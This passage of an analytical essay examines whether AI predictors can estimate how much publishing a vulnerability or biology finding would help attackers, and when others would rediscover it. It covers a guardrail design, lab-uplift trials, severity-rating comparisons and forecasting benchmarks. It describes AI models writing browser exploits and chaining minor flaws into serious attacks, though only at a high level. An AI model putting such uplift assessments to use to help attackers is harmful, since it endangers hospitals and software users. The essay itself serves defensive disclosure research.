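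For uplift, useful statements would cover what a group of attackers lacks, which missing item is holding it back, whether the finding supplies that item, and what defences the group would meet by the time it was ready. When the evidence includes somebody's claim, the Explainer must also propose that claim as a statement to assess. For example, if a post on a criminal forum advertises a working attack, the statements must include "the advertised attack works".

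Take the criminal group whose chance of a successful attack on a hospital network rose from 2% to 7% when it could read about the flaw. Assuming that this flaw is the group's only way in, the estimate might break down as follows:

| Statement | If the flaw stays secret | If the custodian publishes |
|---|---|---|
| The group learns of the flaw in time | 20% | 70% |
| If so, it can turn the flaw into a working attack | 25% | 25% |
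| If so, the hospital hasn't yet repaired its servers | 40% | 40% |
| The attack succeeds (product of the three) | 2% | 7% |

This is more useful than the uplift of 5 percentage points alone, partly because it shows how much a faster repair could achieve. If publication came with a fix that reduced the 40% to 10%, the group's chance would be 1.75%, slightly lower than if the flaw had stayed secret.

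It also gives experts something specific to dispute. An expert might object to using 25% in both columns, since a group able to find the flaw unaided is probably better than average at exploiting it. If that group has a 60% chance of building the attack, the chance of success without publication rises to 4.8%, and uplift falls from 5 points to 2.2. The Explainer's proposals about which statements depend on which therefore matter as much as the statements themselves.

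Averaging over samples can fail when most of the danger comes from an unlikely scenario. Suppose nearly all the risk depends on one group having secretly built a tool that spreads attacks automatically, and the predictor assigns this a probability of 0.5%. A hundred samples would miss the scenario about 61% of the time, and the averaged risk would be far too low. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not an independent source of truth, so it doesn't provide a second opinion. The 70%, the 25% and the 40% come from the same predictor whose 7% the custodian doubted.

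### Choosing the harmful event

The guardrail only protects against the event, *H*, that people have specified. Bengio and colleagues treat the choice of *H* as a moral judgement for humans to make. They say that a definition that could withstand a system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is acceptable for the predictor because training never rewards it for causing or avoiding *H*.

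An imperfect *H* can still lead to bad decisions about disclosure. *H* is either true or false, so an attack that shuts down just under half the hospitals doesn't count, and one that shuts down all of them counts no more than one that shuts down 51%. A custodian could run the check on several events of different severity and withhold the finding if any of them reaches the threshold.

Making *H* broader isn't necessarily more cautious. Suppose the custodian changes it to "a cyberattack disrupts at least 20 hospitals", which has a 30% chance of happening without publication and 31% with it. Publication now adds one percentage point, ten times as much as in the original example, but Δ is only 0.05, so the system releases the finding.

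An ambiguous *H* can have the same effect. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to account for several readings of an unclear *H*, so that a dangerous reading makes the guardrail more likely to withhold the finding. But suppose the predictor gives equal weight to the narrow event, where the risk goes from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the broad one. Its averaged estimates are 15.05% without release and 15.6% with it, so Δ is about 0.04. On the narrow reading alone, Δ would be 0.69, which is enough to block the finding. It would be safer to calculate Δ for each reading and use the largest.

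#### Small risks and large ones

These problems arise because log-odds mainly measure proportional change. A rise from one in a billion to one in a hundred million gives a Δ of 2.30, and a rise from one in a thousand to one in a hundred gives 2.31. If *H* would cost a billion dollars, the first rise adds about 9 dollars to expected harm and the second adds 9 million. With an α of 0.3, the guardrail would withhold both findings. But it would release a finding that raised the risk from 20% to 25%, which has a Δ of 0.29 and adds 50 million dollars.

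The design partly corrects for this by replacing any probability below a small number ε with ε before taking log-odds. If ε is one in a million, the first of these findings has a Δ of zero and the system releases it. This stops the guardrail from reacting to negligible risks, but it doesn't address large increases that start from a high baseline.

In an earlier post, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio asked whether an AI system could be provably unlikely to take a harmful action, which concerns the size of the risk rather than its proportional change. A custodian probably needs to limit both, and could do so by keeping α and also refusing any release that adds more than a fixed amount of expected harm.

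### When silence is also risky

Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and they say that cases where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis. Vulnerable software is one such case, because the servers stay exposed until somebody repairs them. The formula can still favour release when the predictor is confident that withholding the answer is more dangerous. The assumption matters when the predictor is unsure, because lowering α to allow for errors makes the system withhold more findings, which does harm if some of them would have helped defenders.

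The design also sets a limit, which Bengio and colleagues call *A*<sub>safe</sub>, on how much all the system's guarded answers together may raise the log-odds of *H*, compared with a system that never answers. A permanently silent system therefore has an added risk of exactly zero, however many attacks it could have prevented by warning the maintainers.

A separate limit is necessary because releases that are individually acceptable can add up to an unacceptable risk. Suppose the custodian's predictor finds 400 flaws in a month and each has a Δ of 0.01, far below an α of 0.3. If the increases add, the total is 4, which multiplies the odds of *H* by about 55 and raises its probability from 0.1% to about 5.2%. Including past releases in the context *c* doesn't solve this, because each new finding is then compared with a baseline that includes the risk added by the earlier ones.

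Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the per-answer rule doesn't guarantee the overall limit, even for a predictor that matches the ideal posterior. Anyone who deploys the system has to work out how the individual increases combine. One option they mention is to divide the overall limit among the releases. If *A*<sub>safe</sub> were 1, each of the 400 flaws would get 0.0025, enough to raise a 0.1% risk to 0.10025%, and no predictor is likely to measure a difference that small. Another option is to keep a running budget and subtract each release's Δ from it. A custodian could then use most of the budget for the few findings that defenders need most, although many small errors in Δ could still add up to a large one.

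## How well can models judge how much a finding would help attackers?

The decision model and the guardrail both need uplift estimates that are at least roughly right. Checking these estimates requires a true answer to compare them with, and the closest thing to one comes from a randomised trial. This is like the earlier test with two teams, except that it assigns people to the groups by chance.

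### What a measured answer looks like

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in biology. The trial tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

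The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

The measured uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points, but with so few successes, chance could easily have produced that gap. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models is 6.6%, the rate with them could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. The result is therefore consistent with models greatly reducing beginners' chances of success or more than doubling them.

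Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, which left the trial with a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main measure. There were other signs of modest help. A larger share of the people with models reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at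 growing cells about six days sooner.

A trial this small can still reveal a large forecasting error. Suppose a predictor had forecast that 27% of the people with models would succeed. If that were the true rate, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. A forecast of 10% is much harder to reject, because a true rate of 10% would produce four or fewer successes about one time in nine.

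#### A finding is not a model

The trial measured help from a model, which participants could question about anything for eight weeks. But a finding is one fixed piece of information, and it helps only if it supplies something the attackers lack. In the trial, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and participants with access to the models requested the correct materials no more often than the others did. A correct published method might have helped them choose materials, but it might have been useless to someone still struggling to keep cells alive.

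A trial of the library flaw would therefore have to give both teams the same AI models, since real attackers have them too, and tell only one team about the flaw. It would also need large teams to detect a small uplift, which would mean telling many people about the flaw. A custodian can risk telling five trusted testers about a dangerous flaw, but probably not 300.

### How well do human forecasters do?

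People are the obvious standard of comparison for a predictor, and the same trial gives some idea of how good they are. While its results were still unknown, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, asked 77 people to forecast them. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the forecasts with the outcome:

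| | Success without models | Success with models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group overestimated both numbers. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were furthest off, but that ranking is uncertain because there were only 17 of them.

The forecasts look more accurate as ratios. The overall medians imply that models would multiply success by about 2.25, which is inside the trial's wide interval. The virologists' medians imply a ratio of 1.3, close to the later estimate of 1.4 per task. So these forecasters mostly misjudged how hard the work was, and the trial's results are too imprecise to show whether they also misjudged how much the models helped.

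This matters to a custodian because uplift in percentage points depends on the baseline as well as the ratio. A forecaster who correctly expects a finding to double attackers' chances, but thinks those chances start at 30% instead of 3%, will overestimate the uplift tenfold. The guardrail is less sensitive to this mistake because it compares log-odds.

Most participants in an earlier survey made the opposite error, underestimating how quickly AI would improve. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most participants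 expected AI to reach that level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

In these two surveys, experts underestimated how well models could answer questions about laboratory work and overestimated how many beginners would complete that work with a model's help. A predictor that learned about misuse mainly from experts' writing could pick up both errors.

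Nobody can check the 0.3% or the 1.5% directly, but there is reason to doubt that they are consistent. A model had already passed the virology test when Parry and colleagues ran their survey, so by the earlier experts' reasoning the risk should have been near 1.5%. The median forecaster in the survey still estimated 0.3%, even though the question covered a slightly broader kind of outbreak. The two panels were different, and the second may have had good reasons to discount a test score. But a custodian who used the first panel's estimate would have planned for five times the risk that the second panel estimated.

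Even a very clear trial result would not show how success in a laboratory exercise translates into harm, so forecasters would still have to judge that. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded and only 5% of those without. The median forecast probability of a large outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecast risk therefore slightly more than doubled in response to a fivefold uplift in the laboratory, and nobody has data that could show whether that increase is right.

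### How accurately do models rate the flaws they find?

The largest body of evidence on models judging their own findings comes from software. Anthropic uses its Claude models, including an early version of one called Claude Mythos Preview, to search open-source programs for flaws. Claude rates each flaw as critical, high, medium or low, and for many of them an outside security firm then gives its own rating. Anthropic (2026) publishes a comparison, which by 2 November covered 1,868 flaws:

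| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

The two ratings are identical for 88.0% of the flaws and at most one level apart for 97.9%. Anthropic reported almost the same rates in April, 89% and 98%, for a much smaller set of 198 reports.

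The second percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because the firms rated most of these flaws as high, which is one level from both critical and medium. A program that called every flaw "high" would be within one level 97.1% of the time. But it would match the firms' ratings exactly only 65% of the time, so Claude's 88% reflects some skill.

Claude was least reliable on the flaws it considered most dangerous. It rated 302 flaws critical, and the firms agreed on 170 of them, or 56%. It gave a lower rating to only 19 of the 189 flaws that the firms called critical. Overall, it rated 169 flaws too high and 56 too low. A custodian who relied on these ratings would rarely overlook a critical flaw but would often treat a less serious one as an emergency.

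#### Which flaws are in the sample

The 88% probably overstates how often Claude and the firms would agree across everything Claude finds. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that reviewers had earlier checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and confirmed 62.4% of them at that level. The corresponding share in the November table is 96%. Only about 9% of the earlier findings turned out not to be flaws, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

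Claude may have improved in the meantime. Selection is another likely cause, because the table covers only flaws in Anthropic's public disclosure ledger, and the company prioritizes reporting critical and high-severity ones. A finding that reviewers downgrade may be less likely to reach the table. Claude's opinion, which Anthropic records before any outside review, may also have influenced the firms.

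A smaller comparison gives a much worse result. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports an analysis by Echo, a software supply chain security company. For 27 of the flaws that had received public identification numbers by late May, Echo compared Mythos Preview's ratings with those of the programs' maintainers and with independent scores. Fourteen of the 27 ratings didn't match. The model had overstated 13 of those, and only one of its eight "critical" ratings was confirmed.

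The choice of judge explains part of the difference between 88% and Echo's 48%. A security firm can reproduce a flaw and see its effect on the program, but a maintainer also knows how people use the program. Mythos Preview gave a critical rating to a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates tasks across many computers. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10, which counts as low, because an attacker would need to already have a privileged internal credential. The model also rated a flaw in the storage program MinIO as critical, while an outside firm rated it high and the maintainers settled on medium. Comparing the model's rating only with the firm's would have shown an error of one level instead of two.

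Maintainers aren't always right either, and some have an interest in playing down flaws in their own software. Anthropic notes that one maintainer may call a flaw critical where another would call it low. Its policy is still to defer to the maintainer in most disagreements about severity, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

Echo's sample is also small and not random. Its 27 cases are too few to give a precise error rate, and flaws that get a public record early are those that somebody has already confirmed and fixed. Still, the errors in both comparisons are towards overstatement. Garrity complained in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic publishes the ratings without their component scores, so outsiders can't tell which assumption Claude gets wrong. Claude may overrate flaws in general, or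 mainly those it found itself.

#### Why severity is not uplift

The custodian couldn't forecast uplift from severity ratings alone, even if they were perfect. Severity in these comparisons means impact, as defined in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Like the White House's question about harm, it doesn't account for what attackers could do without the finding. If every criminal group already knows about the library flaw, its severity is still critical, but publishing it gives almost no uplift.

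A low-severity flaw can also help attackers a lot. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both tried Mythos Preview and reported that the model could combine several low-severity flaws into one serious attack, according to the research institute Epoch AI. A criminal who already has the other flaws needed for such an attack may gain more from the last minor one than from another critical flaw.

The uplift from the same flaw also changes with attackers' tools. Anthropic took 50 known flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript and gave its models five attempts at each, starting from a crash already found. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of the 250 attempts (72.4%), while the older Claude Opus 4.6 produced one in only two attempts. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic ran the test itself and removed some of Firefox's protections, so the success rate against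 a normal copy of Firefox would be lower.

The earlier forecast for the criminal group and the hospital network assumed the group had a 25% chance of turning the library flaw into an attack. If an AI model raised that chance to 72%, the group's chance of success would be 5.8% with the flaw secret and 20.2% with it public, so the uplift would grow from 5 percentage points to about 14. A correct forecast could therefore become much too low when criminals get a better model.

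In tests like the one on Firefox, AI agents can replace human testers, so a custodian can measure this part of uplift over hundreds of attempts without telling anyone else about the flaw.

### Can a model play the part of an expert panel?

Other researchers have asked models about attackers' chances more directly. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, splits a cyberattack into steps and estimates the probability that attackers complete each one. It then estimates how far those probabilities would rise if the attackers had an AI capable of solving certain test problems. Human experts can make these estimates, but they are slow and expensive, so *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also describes simulated experts. A single language model receives profiles of different cybersecurity specialists, analyses the problem as each one, and gives an estimate with its reasons.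 The method then combines the estimates.

SaferAI checked this arrangement in four ways. The researchers tested whether the model could predict from a description how long a hacking challenge takes to solve, and whether it expected more uplift from an AI that can solve harder problems. They also tested whether its estimates moved in the right direction when the imagined attackers were stronger or the defences better, and they compared the general trends in its estimates with those from human experts.

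These checks are sensible, but they mostly test whether the estimates are consistent. A model whose uplift figures were all ten times too low could pass the first three. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack. In a ransomware scenario, human experts expected much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times larger. The human estimates also varied much more, and a few very high ones pulled up the average.

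A tenfold difference is enough to reverse a decision, as it did in the decision model when the harm rate *u* rose from $10 million to $100 million a year.

It isn't clear whether the human or the simulated experts were closer to the truth, because there is no outcome to compare their estimates with. The biology trial gives reason not to assume that the humans were right. The close agreement among the simulated experts isn't a reason to trust them either, because they are profiles of one model and share its blind spots. Different models don't necessarily agree. Researchers reported in January 2026 that AI evaluators disagreed strongly when they rated research for its potential for misuse.

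Human experts have made similar estimates for computer worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine on their own. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines worms that destroy data, such as WannaCry, and identifies the need for an "elite exploit" as the main obstacle for attackers. Such an exploit spreads without any action by the victim, takes control of the machine, and works against widely used software. A small group of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters estimated how the risk would change if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop these exploits. Their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

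These numbers are only informed guesses, because the sample was small and nobody can check the answers. The method is more useful to a custodian than the numbers are. Once the experts had agreed on a bottleneck, the question about any finding became fairly concrete: does it supply an elite exploit, or most of one? EternalBlue, the stolen tool behind WannaCry, did. A predictor can answer that sort of question from technical facts, and testers can check the answer, but estimating whether the exploit would lead to billions of dollars in damage still depends on judgement.

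### Forecasts that real attacks can test

People routinely score forecasts of whether attackers will exploit a software flaw against what actually happens. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model rather than a chatbot, gives every publicly listed flaw a probability that attackers will use it within the next 30 days, and updates it daily. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), its inputs include the software's maker, the flaw's age, words in its description, online discussion of it and any public code for exploiting it. EPSS doesn't forecast how much damage an attack would do.

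Scoring EPSS is simple in principle, because it makes predictions for hundreds of thousands of flaws every day and its developers can see a month later which ones attackers used. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) gives an example from December 2022 for the third version of EPSS. A company that repaired every flaw with a probability of at least 36% would have fixed 67.8% of those attackers used in the following month, and 78.5% of its repairs would have been on flaws that attackers used.

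The fifth and current version of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a score of 0.633 on data from May, compared with 0.514 for the fourth version. The score measures how well the system ranks flaws that attackers used above those they didn't. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect ranking would score 1. Empirical Security helps develop EPSS, so these are the developer's own figures.

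A model can rank flaws well and still give inaccurate probabilities. Halving every EPSS probability would leave the order of the flaws and the ranking score unchanged, but the forecasts would be far too low. Empirical Security says it also improved the system's calibration, though the announcement includes no measurement of it. A ranking is enough for a defender who can repair only 100 flaws this week, but a custodian who multiplies a probability by a dollar figure needs the probability itself to be accurate.

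#### A harder test

Tests across all published flaws include old ones that attackers have used for years, which makes prediction easier. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, set a task closer to the custodian's. They took 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025 and looked up the probability that EPSS, then in its fourth version, gave each one 30 days after publication. They then checked which flaws the US cybersecurity agency CISA added to its catalogue of known exploited flaws over the next 180 days, and found only 40.

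The 5% of flaws with the highest EPSS probabilities included 16 of the 40 that entered the catalogue. A random 5% would have included about two. The top 5% by the standard severity score included five, or at most nine depending on how the many ties are broken, which is further evidence that severity is a poor guide to what attackers do. But EPSS missed 24 of the 40, and more than 99% of the 1,919 flaws on its list did not enter the catalogue in that period. For flaws from the first three months of 2026, EPSS found three of 11 and the severity score found four, but these numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion.

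A custodian who asks for the probability of "exploitation" has to decide which record determines whether a flaw counts as exploited, and the choice makes a big difference. CISA's catalogue is a narrow list, whereas Empirical Security has evidence that attackers use around 12,000 flaws of all ages every month. A flaw missing from the catalogue may still have harmed someone.

The test also leaves out the flaws that a custodian deciding whether to publish would care about most, which are those exploited early. By the thirtieth day, CISA had already listed 92 flaws from the same group, more than twice as many as it added in the following 180 days. Martinuz and Ceravolo excluded these 92 because their exploitation was already known and could no longer be predicted.

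Forecasting is harder before publication because much of the useful evidence, such as public exploit code and online discussion, appears only once people know about a flaw. One flaw in the study had an EPSS probability of 3.5% a week after publication and 63.8% by the thirtieth day, and CISA listed it about seven weeks later. For a secret finding, the predictor has to rely on the technical details and what it has learned about attackers.

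EPSS also covers only half of the uplift comparison. It estimates how likely attackers are to use a public flaw, but uplift also requires that estimate for a flaw that stays secret. Public catalogues can't supply outcomes for secret flaws, because listing a flaw makes it public.

The public half would still be a good place to start testing a predictor. Its developers could take flaws published after its training ended, show it only what the discoverer knew on the day before publication, and ask how likely each flaw was to be exploited within 30 days. The 2025 group contained roughly 4,000 flaws a month, so they would soon know whether the predictor does better than EPSS's first score for each flaw, and whether its probabilities match how often flaws are actually exploited.

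## How well can models predict when others will reach a finding?

Rediscovery forecasts take much longer to check than EPSS forecasts, and nobody seems to have tested them on a large scale. The closest substitute is to have models predict when a scientific advance will first become public and compare their predictions with the actual dates.

### What models got right and wrong in CUSP

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models forecast scientific advances, using a set of questions called CUSP. It covers 4,760 advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. Most come from the journals *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the rest from popular AI papers and records of benchmark scores. GPT-4o turned the papers' abstracts into questions, and Grok-3 removed those that were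 vague or didn't match the abstract, leaving 17,429 questions of four kinds.

One paper, from December 2025, was about compounds that act on the same receptor as morphine. In mice, they strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without worsening the side effects on breathing and the heart. CUSP put these questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

- Will anyone show this by December 2025? GPT-5.4 said no. It said yes to an altered version in which the compounds didn't strengthen the pain relief. CUSP counts both answers as wrong.
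- Which of four mechanisms is most likely to achieve it? GPT-5.4 chose the wrong one.
- In which month will it happen? GPT-5.4 said November 2029, almost four years late.
- How would you solve the problem? GPT-5.4 wrote a detailed plan, and an AI judge scored such plans out of 10.

GPT-5.4 usually did better than this at choosing the mechanism. The table gives results for advances that became public after each model's training data ended:

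| Model | Right mechanism (chance: 25%) | Whether it would occur (chance: 50%) | Median error in date | Dates within six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.2% | 49.1% | 6.5 months late | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 52.6% | 13 months late | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58.9% | 48.0% | 10 months late | 32.4% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 51.9% | 26 months late | 13.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 46.6% | 52.6% | 12 months late | 30.8% |
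| LLaMA 3.3 | 43.4% | 45.3% | 4 months late | 45.7% |

The models are best at predicting how a finding works, which is the help a custodian needs least because it already knows. A custodian needs help with timing, and GPT-5.4's predicted dates were 9.5 months late on average. LLaMA 3.3 appeared to predict dates best, but this was probably luck. It gave dates around the middle of 2025 for a great many advances, and that happens to be near the middle of the period CUSP covers.

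GPT-5.4's plans scored 5.04 out of 10 overall but only 3.3 for matching the method that researchers actually used, up from 2.2 for GPT-4o. Newer models improved mostly in other ways, such as technical detail, where the score rose from 2.9 to 6.2 between the same two models. A long, convincing account of how a rival will reach the finding is therefore weak evidence that the rival will use that method.

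#### Is GPT-5.4 worse than always saying no?

GPT-5.4 did about as well as random guessing on Wu and colleagues' yes-or-no questions. It scored 49.1% on a measure that gives true and altered claims equal weight, and always answering no would score 50% on that measure. Wu and colleagues report that always answering no would score 57.0%, but that figure isn't comparable with GPT-5.4's score because it is just the share of claims in the set that were altered.

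The altered claims are also an odd test of foresight. One paper reported a thin film that blocks about 70 decibels of electromagnetic interference, and the altered question used 75. Few experts could have predicted which figure a laboratory would reach. GPT-5.4 scored only 59.9% on a sample of the questions even when it could search the whole web, including for the papers, so the format must account for part of the difficulty. A custodian asking about one specific flaw wouldn't have this problem.

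GPT-5.4 was overconfident on the yes-or-no questions. Across all of them, its average confidence was 70%, but it was right only about half the time. It was much better calibrated when choosing the mechanism, with an average confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 82%. A custodian therefore can't assume that a model that is well calibrated about how something works will also be well calibrated about whether it will happen.

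### Are the dates really too late?

CUSP includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, so even a forecaster with correct probabilities would seem to predict them too late. For example, if a model correctly gave an advance a 30% chance of happening by then and a 70% chance of happening later, CUSP would score the forecast only in the 30% of cases where the advance happened by then.

A small calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that after GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, each of many possible advances had a constant monthly chance of happening, with a mean wait of 18 months. About a third would happen within seven months, by the end of March 2026, and those would take 3.3 months on average. A perfect forecaster who had to give a single date might give the median, 12.5 months away. For the advances in the sample, that date would be 9.2 months too late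 on average, almost exactly GPT-5.4's error.

The 18 months is an assumption, and a different value would change the gap. So the calculation doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is unbiased, only that an unbiased model could have an average error of 9.5 months. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that CUSP reflects how they selected the events, but they don't discuss how this affects the dates. They describe the lateness as a systematic bias in the models, but their data doesn't establish that.

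The same problem affects the comparison with a simple rule. CUSP scores a date that is *d* months off as exp(−0.1*d*), so a six-month error scores 0.55. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.270, while always guessing the average date of the advances after its cutoff would have scored 0.857. But those advances all fall within seven months, so a guess near the middle can't be far off. A real forecaster wouldn't know that the advance would happen within those seven months.

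One of the questions was a real forecast, since nobody knew the answer beforehand. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI systems operate a computer, was 79.6%, and Wu and colleagues asked the models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.4% in May, sooner than any of the models had predicted. Because this was a real forecast, it is better evidence that the models' predictions run late. But it's only one case, and when researchers ask many questions about the future, the first ones they can score are those where progress was fast.

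#### Some dates were far too early

The average also includes answers that probably weren't forecasts. Half of GPT-5.4's dates were at least seven months late, 22.5% were within six months of the correct date, and the remaining 27.5% must have been at least seven months early. Since no advance in CUSP is later than March 2026, those early dates fall in August 2025 or before, a period that GPT-5.4's training data covers. The model presumably confused the new advance with something that already existed, which is a different error from misjudging the speed of research. Of the other answers, 69% were at least seven months late, so the average of 9.5 months understates how late the genuine forecasts were.

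GPT-5.4's answers also depended on the form of the question. On CUSP questions about whether a real advance would occur by the month it actually did, GPT-5.4 answered yes 63.5% of the time. Yet at least half of its date forecasts for advances after its cutoff were later than the actual date, and a late forecast implies a no. The 63.5% also includes older advances, so the two samples aren't identical. A custodian could catch such contradictions by asking for both the median date and the probability of rediscovery by each of several dates.

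### What would a late forecast cost?

Suppose the lateness is real, and the true mean rediscovery time for the flaw in the file-unpacking library is 9 months. A predictor that is 9.5 months late would predict 18.5 months. In the decision model, publishing costs 10 million dollars. With a mean of 18.5 months, the expected harm from withholding is 8.8 million dollars, so the custodian withholds the flaw. With the true mean of 9 months, the expected harm from withholding is 13.0 million dollars, so the custodian's decision adds 3 million dollars to the expected harm compared with publishing.

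Publishing and withholding are equally good when the mean rediscovery time is about 15 months, so overestimating it by 9.5 months changes the decision only if the true mean is between 5.5 and 15 months. If the true mean is 3 months, the prediction is 12.5 months and the custodian still publishes. If it is 3 years, withholding is the right choice anyway.

Subtracting 9.5 months from every forecast would introduce new errors if the lateness in CUSP comes from selection. Suppose the true mean is 24 months and the predictor forecasts 24. The corrected forecast would be 14.5 months, and the custodian would publish at a cost of 10 million dollars when withholding would have cost 7.4 million. Before correcting the forecasts, the custodian needs to know how late they are on a list of possible discoveries fixed in advance, including those that never happened.

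### A second discovery is a different question

CUSP is about first discoveries, while a custodian wants to know when somebody else will rediscover a finding. Knowing that the finding exists and roughly what it took to reach it removes one large uncertainty. A forecaster in 2025, by contrast, couldn't be sure that the compounds in the morphine study would work at all. The custodian's remaining uncertainty is mostly about how many other people are looking, what tools they have, and whether they would publish.

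The results for first discoveries could be too pessimistic, since a predictor doesn't have to judge whether the flaw is real. But attackers hide their discoveries, which leaves the predictor fewer past examples to learn from, so the results could also be too optimistic. CUSP has no separate category for software security, and scores varied a lot between fields. Across the six models, the average date score was 0.481 for AI, 0.272 for biology and 0.198 for chemistry.

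Wu and colleagues tested how well GPT-5.4 could predict the dates of 123 advances made after its training cutoff. Letting it search for information from before the cutoff raised its date score only from 0.24 to 0.31. With unrestricted search, which could turn up the answer, it scored 0.75. The older literature therefore contained few clues to these dates that GPT-5.4 could use.

People did better than GPT-4o in a smaller comparison. Given the same background material on 100 AI advances, they answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, against 52.5% for GPT-4o, and their date score was 0.65, against 0.54. The researchers recruited them after many of the advances had happened and told them to skip any they recognised, but half-remembering some results probably still helped them. GPT-4o was also an old model by then, and its date predictions were the worst of the six in the main test.

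### Other tests of forecasting research

Stronger models than GPT-5.4 have come out since, but there is little evidence on whether they forecast research better. *Reconstruction* (2026) tests whether models can recover a paper's idea from the works it cites. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 15.4 on papers dated up to the end of January 2026 and 12.0 on later ones. This drop of about a fifth would fit the model having seen some of the older papers in training, but the margins of error are wide enough that it could be chance.

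*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) finds clearer signs of this problem in general forecasting. It compares GPT-5.5's scores on past questions with the scores that earlier OpenAI models earned in real time. GPT-5.5's advantage jumps by 0.078 at December 2025, when its training data ends. A custodian who tested a predictor on old discoveries could therefore mistake its memory of them for an ability to predict them. In CUSP, the differences between older and newer advances were modest, so memory doesn't seem to have helped much there.

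#### Recovering an idea from its ingredients

*PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) collected 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025 and defined seven forecasting tasks, such as predicting who will work together and which papers others will cite. In the task most relevant to rediscovery, a model receives the titles and abstracts of the most important works that a future paper cites, and it predicts that paper's title and abstract. An AI judge rates how close the prediction is to the real paper, from 1 to 10.

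GPT-5 scored 5.64 on a scale where a paraphrase of the real abstract scores 10 and an unrelated paper from the same field scores 1.27. Simply returning one of the cited works scores 4.31, only about 1.3 points less than GPT-5. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did no better than GPT-5. Letting GPT-5 search the earlier literature raised its score slightly, to 5.86.

Some individual results were much closer. A September 2025 paper found a direction in a language model's internal activity that indicates whether the model can answer a question from the text it has. GPT-5, with search and with training data that ended a year earlier, proposed nearly the same method and scored 9. This should worry a custodian, because it suggests that anyone who puts the right six papers together may get the finding from a model. But the researchers chose those six papers from the real paper's references. An outsider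 would have to pick them from hundreds of thousands, and a forecast of rediscovery has to include the time that takes.

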